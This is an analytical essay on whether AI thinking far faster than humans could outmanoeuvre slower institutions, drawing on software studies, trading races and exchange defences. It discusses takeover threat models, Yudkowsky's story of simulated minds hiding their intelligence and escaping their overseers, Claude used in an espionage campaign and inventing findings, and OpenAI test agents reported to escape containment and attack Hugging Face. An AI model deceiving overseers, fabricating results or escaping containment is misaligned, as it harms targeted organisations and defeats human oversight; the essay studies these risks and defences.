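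A participant in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asked how anyone could be confident that these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. Amodei partly shares this doubt, since he expects intelligence to find ways around them over time, for example by replacing some animal experiments with experiments on cells. But someone first has to check the cell experiments against the animal experiments, so the early rounds still take as long as before.

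### Waiting for people to change

Even after an invention is finished, people take time to adopt it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan describes speed limits at every stage from invention to everyday use. Factories benefited from electrification only after they had reorganized around it, and self-driving cars took decades because they had to learn by driving. According to his slides, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it.

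*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extends the argument to AI that improves itself, because many limits on a system's power "are (and should be) external" to it. The phrase "and should be" makes this partly a recommendation, since people choose some of these limits. A company that requires a person to approve every payment, for example, could drop that requirement.

Slow adoption across an economy is also weak evidence about how fast a single determined organization could move. A firm that sells an AI tool has to wait for buyers to change their habits, but a firm that uses the tool to trade or to write its own software only has to change its own. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like past technologies. It warns against slowing defences while adversaries speed up their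 attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gets weaker as a fast rival needs the cooperation of fewer people.

### Ways around the wait

The simplest way to avoid waiting is to choose work that involves little of it, such as mathematics, software or the analysis of published accounts. This takes speed and ordinary good sense, since a program is clearly quicker to test than a drug. But some digital work also involves waiting, and AI researchers often have to wait for a model to finish training.

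For work that does need experiments, *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, proposes running them faster, using less material, running many at once, and choosing them better. It gives the example of a laboratory robot that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 nanolitres of each. Someone with enough money could buy more of these robots without having better judgment.

Like extra workers, extra experiments do not by themselves shorten a chain of dependent steps. Running the possible follow-ups before knowing which will matter can save time. If each result could lead to any of ten next experiments, doing the first four steps at once takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 experiments. The robot could handle that many, but a fifth step would bring the total to 11,111. This approach also fails when the second experiment needs something the first one produces, such as a new strain of bacteria.

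Making an experiment smaller can make it faster. *Think Twice* suggests dropping a cell-sized grain of diamond inside a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from a tower. A grain falls a thousandth of a millimetre in about a thousandth of the time that a weight takes to fall a metre. People with ordinary engineering skill could build such devices, given time, so a fast mind could too. But shrinking does not speed up every experiment, since cells divide no faster in a smaller dish.

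A simulation can replace an experiment altogether once someone has checked it against reality. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), Kelly argued that a simulation runs faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, so a complete model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. But a good simulation needs only the details that matter. Astronomers can quickly calculate an eclipse centuries ahead because they can ignore almost everything about the Moon except its motion. Nobody knows which details of a living cell are safe to ignore. A fast mind could test many models against past experiments, but where those are few or ambiguous, it would need good judgment about which model to trust. It would also have to wait for the simulations to run, since thinking faster does not speed up the computer running them.

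Careful planning can reduce the number of rounds of experiments. Suppose one of a thousand bottles contains a contaminant. Testing half the bottles together, then half of the suspect ones, and so on, finds it after ten rounds. A better method numbers the bottles in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepares ten mixtures. The first contains a drop from every bottle whose first digit is 1, the second a drop from every bottle whose second digit is 1, and so on. These can all be tested in one round, and the ten results give the digits of the contaminated bottle's number. This method is well known, and a fast mind of ordinary talent would have plenty of time to find and apply it.

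*Think Twice* makes a much stronger claim, that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to discover. That would take better judgment, because a scheme for testing bottles doesn't help someone who hasn't thought to suspect them. One of the essay's own examples suggests that extra time is a poor substitute for such judgment. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to build hot-air balloons, but the first recorded balloon flew in 1783, after many people had had centuries to think of the idea.

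### When programmers got faster

Software development shows what happens when one step of a process speeds up and the next does not. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review, and merging adds them to the shared code. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers began using AI in different months, so the study compared the change in each one's output with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same over that period.

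The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI, combining a jump of about 12% when a developer started using it with a larger gain that grew with use. The tools were not assigned at random, and estimates of the average effect ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the method.

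Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped largely by handing reviews to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Throughput doubled, but AI-written requests took 22% longer from first draft to completion than the same author's other requests in the same month, after adjusting for size.

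Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gains through to when software reaches its users. They combined the public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with Microsoft's data on who used AI tools. They matched each new user of a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. With all the tools together, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code and recorded 180% more commits, which are saved sets of changes. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but total use of apps in their first three months did not rise. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or customers had not found them yet.

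If Amdahl's law applied exactly, people who wrote code 17.3 times faster but released only 1.3 times as much would have a waiting share of about 76%. Measuring speed by commits instead gives about 64%. With waiting shares that large, even infinitely fast coding would multiply releases by only 1.3 to 1.6. The doubling at He and colleagues' company implies a waiting share of at most about half. The share was lower there partly because the company stopped waiting for some of its human reviewers.

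Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible model, in which the output of each stage depends on the material arriving from the stage before, *X*, and on human effort, *H*. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This number measures how easily one input replaces the other, and zero would mean not at all. If both inputs had equal weight, the standard formula with this elasticity would be

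*Y* = (½ × *X*^−3 + ½ × *H*^−3)^(−1/3)

where *Y* is the stage's output. Starting from *X* = *H* = 1, an unlimited supply of new code with no extra human effort would raise output by only 26%.

These figures probably overstate the waiting share for an organization with no human reviewers, because much of the delay comes from other people's thinking, which a fast organization could also speed up. Suppose a software change takes eight hours to write, eight hours for a colleague to review and ten minutes for a computer to test. If only the writer becomes 50 times faster, the change still takes more than eight hours, a speed-up of 1.9. If the reviewer also becomes 50 times faster, the change takes 29 minutes, a speed-up of 33. The share of the original time that counts as waiting falls from 51% to 1%.

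Such an organization would take some risks in exchange. A study by He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that the company later had to undo, and no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that their measures miss many defects. A reviewer that is a copy of the writer may also miss the mistakes the writer missed. Fast reviewers would not remove the wait for customers, and the app marketplaces suggest that customers matter a great deal. Demirer and colleagues note that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI, so their figures may not carry over to other industries.

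### Which strategic work waits longest

Outside software, there are few good measurements of the share of time spent waiting, so the ratings below are rough judgments based on what each activity has to wait for.

| Activity | What faster thinking shortens | What it still waits for | Waiting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software attack | Reading code, finding flaws, writing attacks | Test runs, and sometimes a victim's mistake | Very low |
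| Short-term trading | Analysis and choice of orders | New prices and news | Very low |
| Software defence | Finding flaws and writing repairs | Owners who must install the repairs | Low for writing, often high for installing |
| Persuasion | Research and writing | People who must read, listen and come to trust | High for each listener |
| Law | Research and drafting | Opponents' replies and court dates | Low for a contract, high for a lawsuit |
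| Manufacturing | Design and scheduling | Construction, processing and delivery | High |
| Weapons | Design and planning | Materials, production, field tests and training | High, except for software |

Attacking software involves less waiting than defending it. An attacker can practise on its own copy of a program and needs only one flaw. A defender may write the repair just as quickly, but a hospital may have to wait for a quiet night before restarting its machines. The attacker's advantage shrinks if the defender runs all the affected computers itself and can update them automatically.

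In trading, waiting is a small share of the work only over short periods. A fund that bets on a factory opening in two years has to wait two years to learn whether it was right, however quickly it decided. Speed helps it find such bets before others do, but not collect on them sooner.

If a campaigner takes one minute to write a message and the recipient takes three minutes to read it, thinking faster can save at most a quarter of the total time. But a fast mind can write to other people while the first person reads. At 10,000 times human speed, and with enough computing power, it could write 30,000 such messages in those three minutes. Its advantage is the number of people it can reach, though building trust with any one of them may still take months.

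Lawyers can finish a contract as soon as both sides agree on the wording, so there would be little waiting if both used fast systems. A lawsuit, however, has to follow the court's calendar. A fast litigant could prepare for every likely reply in advance and never need an extension, but it could not make the hearing happen sooner.

Manufacturing and conventional weapons have the longest delays, because faster thinking does not make a furnace heat up sooner or a crew learn to use new equipment faster. An advanced chip spends roughly three months in the factory after engineers finish designing it. Better scheduling can save significant time in a badly run plant by shortening the queues between machines. Weapons that are mainly software, such as a program that guides a drone, have shorter delays, closer to those of software attacks, but engineers still have to test them in the field.

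A plan that combines these activities takes at least as long as its slowest necessary part. If a machine made a fortune in a month of trading and then spent two years building a factory, the plan would take more than two years, and others could see the factory going up. The machine could save most of that time by buying a finished factory, if it found an owner willing to sell.

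## Contests in which one side moves faster

A rival who notices the machine building a factory can buy out the suppliers, build a factory of its own or complain to a regulator. The machine's lead then depends on how much it can do before the rival's response takes effect.

### Moves, reactions and preparation

A faster competitor can make more moves in the same period, react to events sooner, and prepare more carefully between its rival's moves. Which of these advantages matter depends on the contest. In chess by post, the players alternate, so a faster mind gets no extra moves and gains nothing by replying quickly. It benefits only from the extra preparation, and in Jones's work with Hex programs that benefit eventually flattened. When two firms spot the same underpriced share, the first to order gets it, whether it is ahead by a thousandth of a second or an hour. In a price war or a battle,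 both sides can act whenever they like, so all three advantages help.

Extra moves help only if they can be carried out. A company that tests forty versions of an advertisement while its competitor tests one will learn a great deal, but a general who changes his orders forty times in an hour will mostly confuse his soldiers, because they can't act on orders that quickly.

### The decision cycle

In any prolonged contest, each side repeatedly observes the situation, decides what to do and acts, in a loop called the decision cycle. The best-known version comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military strategist. He added a step, "orient", for making sense of the observations. Boyd argued that a side that completes its cycles faster can keep its opponent responding to a situation that no longer exists.

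Suppose a supermarket chain collects its competitors' prices on Monday, sets its own by Thursday and changes its labels on Sunday. A quicker chain cuts the price of coffee on Monday morning. On Wednesday, after seeing the sales figures, it puts coffee back up and cuts the price of tea. The slower chain's cheap coffee reaches the shelves on Sunday, four days after the offer it was meant to match has ended. Its managers may have made a sensible decision at every step, but the quicker chain changed its prices twice before they could change theirs once.

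To do this regularly, a competitor has to finish its whole cycle in less than half the time its rival takes. Faster thinking shortens only some of the cycle. If observing takes *o* hours, deciding takes a person *d* hours and acting takes *a* hours, a mind that thinks *s* times faster needs

*o* + *d*/*s* + *a*

hours for each cycle. With one hour to observe, eight to decide and one to act, a person takes ten hours. A machine 50 times faster takes about two hours and ten minutes, so it completes 4.6 cycles for each of the person's. No amount of speed would give it more than five. If observing and acting took four hours each and deciding took two, even an infinitely fast machine would need eight hours, and it could never act twice within the person's cycle.

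A slow opponent can also make some of its decisions in advance. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price doesn't need to make a new decision each time a competitor changes one. The fast side gains most when the right response depends on its latest move and nobody could have planned that response beforehand.

Acting too quickly also has a disadvantage. Someone who turns the shower tap every second, before the water has had time to change temperature, makes it too hot and then too cold. Similarly, a competitor that makes its second move before it can see the result of the first has to guess that result, however long it thought about both moves.

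### People in slow motion

Andrew Critch, an AI risk researcher, thinks a large enough difference in speed would be decisive almost regardless of the details. In about twelve years of explaining the danger from AI, he found that when he described one way it could cause harm, listeners thought of a way to prevent it and stopped worrying. So he began by showing them a slow-motion video of people at a railway station, who hardly seem to move, to illustrate how slow humans might look to a much faster AI.

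Critch tells his listeners that transistors can switch about ten million times faster than brain cells can fire. He asks them to picture AI systems all over the world making decisions and acting at that pace for one calendar year, which would be ten million years of subjective time. To the machines, he says, humans would seem about as active as plants. He concludes that a civilization that much faster than ours could find so many ways to get rid of us that blocking a few of them would make little difference.

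One reply to Critch was that a ten-million-fold difference in processing speed need not produce a ten-million-fold difference in capability. The figure comes from comparing transistors with neurons, and Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate for a whole digital brain is only 10,000. Critch also describes the machines as acting ten million times faster, which is much harder than thinking faster. The energy of a moving object grows with the square of its speed, so moving a drone 100 times faster takes at least 10,000 times the energy, and no existing drone would survive moving that fast.

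Critch's defenders answered that he doesn't need such a large number. With a hundredfold difference, the slower side gets less than four days of thinking for every year the faster side gets. It is hard to imagine a government that met on four days a year holding its own against an equally able one that met every day. This seems to me a much better argument than the one about plants, though it would be

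 stronger if the two governments started out equal. Real governments would begin with the territory, the money and the weapons.

The comparison with plants also overlooks the fact that people control plants because people can plan and plants can't. Squirrels are as quick as people compared with trees, but they don't manage forests. A person slowed down ten thousand times could still plan. People can also set up locks, alarms and laws before a contest begins, and these keep working while people think.

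The critic who raised the question of capability asked for at least one concrete plan that would work for a fast machine and fail for a human. Another participant suggested that a fast machine with human-level ability could hold thousands of conversations at once, giving each person its full attention and moving on from anyone it failed to persuade. It could also consider each sentence from several angles before saying it. With the wages from a thousand remote jobs, it could pay people to do physical work. Many slow copies could hold the conversations and do the jobs just as well, so only the careful choice of words depends on speed.

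### The aliens who suspected nothing

Yudkowsky made a similar case in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, which Rational Animations adapted as a film of the same name in 2024. In the story, stars begin to change brightness one at a time, once a second, in a pattern that turns out to be a picture of about four million bits. The picture takes a month and a half to arrive, and humanity has ten years to study it before the next one comes.

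Over many generations, people work out that they are being simulated on a computer in another universe, and that the aliens who run it are slow and not very bright. They hide their own intelligence, persuade the aliens to connect them to their internet, and trick one of them into making the first of a series of tiny machines. This takes the humans half a billion years, but for the aliens it all happens within three days of starting to talk to them.

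Those figures imply a speed-up factor of about 60 billion, or 60,000 times Bostrom's million-fold case. Three days would be 8,200 years for a mind at a million times human speed, 82 years at 10,000 times, and five months at 50 times. Eighty-two years is still a long time to plan a deception, but in the story a million years pass for the humans before the aliens tell them how to signal back.

Speed is also only one of the humans' advantages. The average person in the story has an IQ of 140, and potential Einsteins are a thousand times more common than in our world. The aliens' Einsteins might be comparable to our undergraduates. Nearly all the scientists on Earth work on the first message, and a hundred million more people later take turns in a crew of nine geniuses, without anyone giving the secret away. In the terms of Bostrom's book, the humans combine speed with numbers and a large lead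 in quality. In the last line, Yudkowsky says the humans won because they were smarter than the aliens and thought faster.

The aliens also make the humans' task easier. They suspect nothing, they have no rival system with which to check what the humans tell them, and their internet is simple to break into. The humans' designs work once built. If one alien had become worried in the first hour and switched the computer off, the humans' half a billion years of planning would have been useless.

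Yudkowsky's stated moral is that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he observed, and that our civilization could have worked out far more from a few pictures if it had ten years for each. That is plausible for simple physical laws. But even in the story, extra thought alone doesn't settle which theory is right. After ten years with the first picture, scientists still have two main theories. The second picture refutes one, and the third forces a major change to the other. An opponent's plans would probably be harder to infer than the laws of physics, because an opponent can change them.

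### AlphaStar and the limits on its hands

The clearest test of speed in a contest took place in 2018 and 2019 in StarCraft II, a computer game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight, all at the same time. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own forces. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a program called AlphaStar to play the game, and announced in January 2019 that it had beaten each of two professionals, TLO and MaNa, by five games to nil.

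DeepMind said that AlphaStar had not won by being quicker. The program had averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about 350 milliseconds on average to respond to what it saw, which is slower than a person's reaction to a simple signal.

Critics replied that the averages were misleading. Professionals click repeatedly to keep their fingers moving, and TLO's keyboard settings could register a long run of commands from a single held key. AlphaStar wasted far fewer actions, and during fights it made more than 1,000 a minute. In one game against MaNa, it attacked with units called Stalkers, which would normally lose to his heavier army. It pulled damaged Stalkers out of the fight and sent them back in, on several fronts at once, with a precision no human could match.

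DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's speed, but the limits were averages too. The strictest limit on short bursts was 600 actions a minute over any five seconds, or 50 actions. If all 50 came in one second, the rate for that second would be 3,000 a minute.

AlphaStar also had advantages unrelated to speed. It could see every visible part of the map at once, while a human has to move a camera. The professionals faced a different version of the program in each game, so they couldn't learn its habits. MaNa won a live game in January against a version that had to move a camera. He repeatedly threatened its base with a small flying squad, and each time AlphaStar brought its main army home. It reacted quickly enough but kept making the same poor decision. This version had trained for only seven days, so the camera may not have been the main reason it lost.

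In October 2019, DeepMind published results in *Nature* for a version of AlphaStar that played under tighter limits. It now used a camera and could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, a limit that TLO had approved. It played anonymously on the game's public servers, using all three armies, and ranked above 99.8% of active players, so it did not need superhuman bursts of action to beat nearly everyone. It was no longer clearly ahead of the best professionals, but the results do not show how much the bursts had helped, because DeepMind had also changed the training, the camera and the opponents.

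Preparation probably mattered more than reactions. Each of the January agents played up to 200 years of games in two weeks of training, around 5,000 times faster than real time, because DeepMind could run many games at once.

### Language models that think while the game goes on

AlphaStar could only play StarCraft. Today's language models are far more general, but often too slow for a contest like that. GPT-6 Astra, at its standard speed of 71 tokens a second, takes seven seconds to write 500 tokens of reasoning. In that time, AlphaStar could have taken about 30 actions, even under the tightest limit on its action rate.

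*Win Fast or Lose Slow*, a 2025 study, tested language models at the fighting game Street Fighter and in a simulated market that rewarded quick trades. Smaller or more heavily compressed models make worse decisions but act sooner, and the gain in speed was often worth the loss in quality. The best balance differed between the two tasks. A system that adjusted the model's size and compression to suit the situation improved the win rate in Street Fighter by up to 80%.

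*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, also from 2025, tested models in games that continue while the model thinks. Models that answered quickly tended to miss what was coming, while the situation could change before models that reasoned at length had finished. Running a quick reasoner alongside a slow one worked better than using either alone, and its advantage grew as the games became harder and the time pressure increased.

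These results suggest that a faster mind would have an advantage even if it thought no better than its rivals, because it could reason at length and still answer in time. On hardware that generates 750 tokens a second, the seven-second pause shrinks to 0.7 seconds. Further speed would stop helping once thinking took much less time than the game's own events.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

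In financial markets, a fast system can seriously harm its owner. On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, an American firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, made unwanted trades for about 45 minutes. The stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), later described what had happened in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

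Knight had prepared new code for a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a feature Knight stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the program that counted how many shares had been bought, and never checked whether the old feature still worked without it. In July 2012, a technician copied the new code to seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work.

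When the market opened, 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server and started the old feature. The count that should have stopped the server was not working, so it kept sending orders. They produced more than four million trades in 154 stocks, an average of roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million closing these positions, or about $170,000 for each second of the error.

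People had chances to stop it. From about 8:01 that morning, well before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old feature by name, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees saw huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. While looking for the cause, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which started the old feature there too and made the problem worse.

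The faulty program had no judgment, so the case does not show how a fast mind with human judgment would fare. A person thinking 50 times faster would have had the equivalent of 74 hours between the first email and the opening, and 37 hours during the error itself, which would have been plenty of time to find the missing code. But the emails went unread because nobody thought they mattered, and a fast mind with the same priorities would have ignored them too.

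Knight's program could act much faster than anyone at the firm could understand what it was doing. A fast mind would face the same danger if its tools acted faster than it received the results. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million, a small sum next to its loss, to settle the first case brought under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the markets. Some of Knight's rivals received better prices while its computer traded, without having to outthink the firm.

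### How long AI intruders had before anyone noticed

Computer intrusions provide more recent evidence. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a spying operation that used its model Claude against about 30 organizations. Anthropic attributed the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people choosing the targets and approving the main steps.

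Anthropic gave typical timings for two stages. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person spent five to twenty minutes, so people accounted for little of the total time in either stage. If Claude had worked 50 times faster, it would have finished its part of the first stage in about one to five minutes, and human review would have taken roughly two-thirds of the total time. The whole stage would have been only 17 to 19 times faster, even if the targets' computers had kept up.

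At its peak, the operation made several requests a second, which no person could do by hand. Much of that rate came from running several copies of Claude against several targets at once. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented findings, including login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent, closing accounts as it found them. It did not say when the campaign had started, so outsiders cannot tell how long detection took. Working without a break let the attackers do more, but Anthropic says the sustained activity, some of which lasted several days, eventually exposed the campaign.

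The timing is clearer for an incident in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the main part of the incident began on 8 July and peaked between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July.

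Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, said that the intruder had moved through its systems over a weekend and that the company had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If it detected the attack on Monday the 13th, the attack would have ended on the 15th, which is hard to reconcile with a peak that was over by the 13th. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the company later corrected its own figure for the length of the campaign, so the early accounts are best treated as provisional.

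OpenAI took longer, although the agents were running on its own systems. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert came two days later. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. It had identified the cause about twelve days after the main activity began. Most of that time passed before anyone at OpenAI knew there was anything to investigate, so thinking faster about the evidence would have saved little time. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

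The agents had the advantage of numbers. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on an improvised board and about 700 that joined the attack. Within hours of one agent finding a way in, hundreds of others were using it. Companies can't normally bring in hundreds of skilled people that quickly, especially on a weekend.

The individual agents may not have needed to be fast. Hugging Face analysed a log of more than 17,000 actions the attacker took over 60 hours. That is about one action every 13 seconds, or a total of about 24 for each of the 700 agents. A small team of people working in shifts could have kept up that average rate, although the actions probably came in bursts and the log does not include what the agents did elsewhere.

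Skill also explains part of the result. OpenAI (2026) described its models' abilities as state of the art and said they had found previously unknown software flaws and used substantial computing to get out of the test environment. Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted by Tom's Hardware, blamed OpenAI for failing to contain them. Both explanations could be right, since a stricter test environment might have stopped agents with the same skill and speed. The incident shows how much a large group of capable agents can do before a company notices, but a single fast agent of ordinary ability might have found no way in.

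## How slower institutions can answer a faster rival

Hugging Face had to work out its response with intruders already in its systems. An institution that expects a faster rival has better options. It can decide beforehand what to do, leave the response to software, buy the same speed, slow the contest down, or rely on assets that a rival cannot take by thinking faster. Wilks thought that more processors would always match raw speed. They cannot for serial work, but he could still be right in practice if these other responses succeed.

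### Deciding in advance

Slow planning can produce a quick reaction, as in Grace's shop, where the staff already know how to handle a thief. Banks also plan ahead when they set a daily limit on cash withdrawals.

Planning ahead works best against problems that arise by chance. Suppose a company's procedures cover 99 of every 100 possible situations. If situations arise by chance, the staff have to improvise one time in a hundred. A rival that can choose the situation will look for the one the procedures miss. If a person needs an hour to check each situation, a mind 50 times faster can check all hundred in two hours. It has to know the procedures first, so keeping them secret helps. Broad rules also help, because they can cover situations nobody foresaw. For example, a rule against paying any new supplier until two employees have telephoned it will stop frauds that nobody has thought of yet,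 though it also delays honest payments to new suppliers.

A rival can also exploit an institution's own rules. If a shop promises to match any advertised price, a competitor can advertise a television at a ruinously low price for an hour and send friends to buy the shop's whole stock at that price. Shops usually exclude short offers for this reason. A faster competitor can look for the next loophole while the shop's managers are still drafting that exclusion.

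### Leaving the response to software

When even a trained employee is too slow, an institution can let a program act. A card company has a second or two to approve a payment, so its software compares the payment with the customer's past spending and decides. The ordinary judgment that people built into the software in advance is enough, because the software applies it before a thief can spend much.

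Fast programs do a lot of damage when they meet a situation that their programmers did not foresee, as happened at Knight Capital. Two programs can also go wrong together even when each follows a sensible rule. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software to price their copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology book. One program charged 0.9983 times its competitor's price, to be slightly cheaper. The other charged 1.270589 times its competitor's price, perhaps because that seller did not own a copy and would have had to buy one to fill an order. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and they eventually passed $23 million, which would take 52 rounds from a starting price of $100.

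Anyone who had glanced at the prices once a week would have noticed. Automated responses are therefore safer when a person sets and checks their limits, but checking brings back some of the delay.

### The race for stale prices

Financial exchanges show what happens when every serious competitor has automated. In high-frequency trading, computers place and cancel orders within tiny fractions of a second. Some of their profit comes from latency arbitrage. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) describes this as an opportunity so mechanical and obvious that capturing it is mainly a contest in speed. Because judgment hardly matters in that contest, it is an unusually good test of what speed alone can win.

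Suppose a firm near New York is offering shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for $100.00 each. In Chicago, the price of futures contracts on the same index jumps, and each share is now worth $100.05. The firm tries to withdraw its offer while its competitors try to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so the firm loses five cents on each share it sells if a competitor's order arrives before its cancellation.

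Matching the competitors' speed does not protect the seller. If six firms, including the seller, have identical equipment and see the news at the same instant, the seller's cancellation arrives first only one time in six. The other five times, a competitor gains five cents a share at the seller's expense. Sellers cover the expected loss by charging everyone slightly more, so investors pay for the race. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of the exchanges, which treat time as continuous, so one firm always gets there first.

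Budish and colleagues studied this trade between Chicago and New York and valued it at about $75 million a year. The opportunity typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, according to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, but it did not become less profitable.

Trading firms caught up with each technical lead within a few years. In 2010, Spread Networks opened an unusually direct fibre-optic cable between Chicago and the New York area. It cost about $300 million and cut a signal's round trip from about 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave towers soon cut it to about nine, and firms that had paid to use the cable had to pay again to keep up.

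Ordinary market data record only the orders that succeed, so for years researchers could not see who had lost a race to trade. Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message, including failed attempts, between traders and the London Stock Exchange for 350 large British companies over 43 trading days in late summer and autumn 2015. The data contained about 2.2 billion messages, with times accurate to a microsecond (a millionth of a second).

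Shares in each of the hundred largest companies had about 537 races a day, or roughly one a minute, and these races made up 22% of the trading in those shares. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. A human reaction time of a quarter of a second is at least 25,000 times longer. The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth had lost money one second later. Aquilina and colleagues estimated the total prize in the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

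The three most successful firms won about 55% of the races, and the top six won 82%. Those six also made 87% of the losing attempts, because they entered so many races. Copying had therefore spread the necessary speed to about six firms but not much further. These figures come from a single snapshot, about ten years after the start of the period that Budish and colleagues studied. They show that a few firms still held most of the winnings, but not whether they were the same firms as before.

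Slower firms can stay in business because the price of trading includes compensation for the risk of losing a race. Firms outside the top six made 58% of the offers taken in races but did only 20% of the taking. The cost to investors is about half a cent on every $100 traded. A lasting speed advantage has earned the fastest firms a great deal of money, but it has not given them control of the exchanges or of the companies whose shares they trade.

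### Slowing the contest

Unlike most participants in other contests, an exchange can change the rules. One option is a speed bump, a deliberate delay. The exchange has to exempt something, because messages that were all delayed equally would still arrive in the same sequence. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a coil of fibre-optic cable that delays them by 350 microseconds, at least 35 times the usual winning margin in London. IEX watches prices elsewhere without that delay, so it can update some of its customers' orders before a racer's order arrives. Other designs delay buyers but let a seller cancel at once. Several exchanges have proposed speed bumps, and Aquilina and colleagues found no broad agreement among regulators about them.

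Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions instead. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then process them all together at a single price. A seller could withdraw a stale offer at any time before the interval ended. If a competitor is faster by a time δ and the interval lasts τ, speed helps only when news arrives in a window of length δ near the end, which is a fraction

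δ / τ

of all news. With a lead of 10 microseconds and an interval of a tenth of a second, that is one part in 10,000. Even then, the racers would have to outbid one another for the stale offer, which would push its price toward $100.05 and leave little profit.

Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending these races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%. In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish and colleagues wrote that markets would probably also have fewer very brief crashes, because traders would be willing to buy and sell larger amounts at each price.

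The same formula applies outside finance. A call for sealed bids with a common deadline is a batch auction with a long interval. If a machine needs an hour to respond to news and a company needs a day, the machine has a 23-hour lead, so the deadlines would have to be about 96 days apart to limit its advantage to 1% of the news. A city can wait that long to choose a builder for a bridge, but a hospital can't wait that long to respond to a cyberattack.

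Circuit breakers stop trading after an extreme price movement. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. An automatic five-second pause in the main S&P 500 future helped steady prices. Exchanges later added price limits and halts for individual shares. Charles Jones, a finance professor at Columbia University, supported well-designed versions of these in *What do we know about high frequency trading* (2013). He also supported kill switches, which cut off a firm whose software has gone wrong, as Knight's did. But he warned that forcing traders to leave each offer open for a minimum time would discourage them from making offers, because they couldn't withdraw one when its price became out of date.

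A halt limits how many moves the faster side can make, but it also gives that side more time to think. During a fifteen-minute halt, a mind 50 times faster than a person has the equivalent of twelve and a half hours to think, and one 10,000 times faster has 104 days. The extra time matters little if the question is whether a price was a mistake, since a competent person can usually answer that in fifteen minutes. If the next move needs elaborate planning, the halt may help the faster side more than the slower one.

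Slowing a contest also requires somebody with authority over both sides. American shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so an exchange that slows down may lose business to one that doesn't. The firms that win the current races make a lot of money from them, which gives them a strong reason to oppose any change. Rival governments have no authority above them, so they would need a treaty and a way to check that the other side was keeping it.

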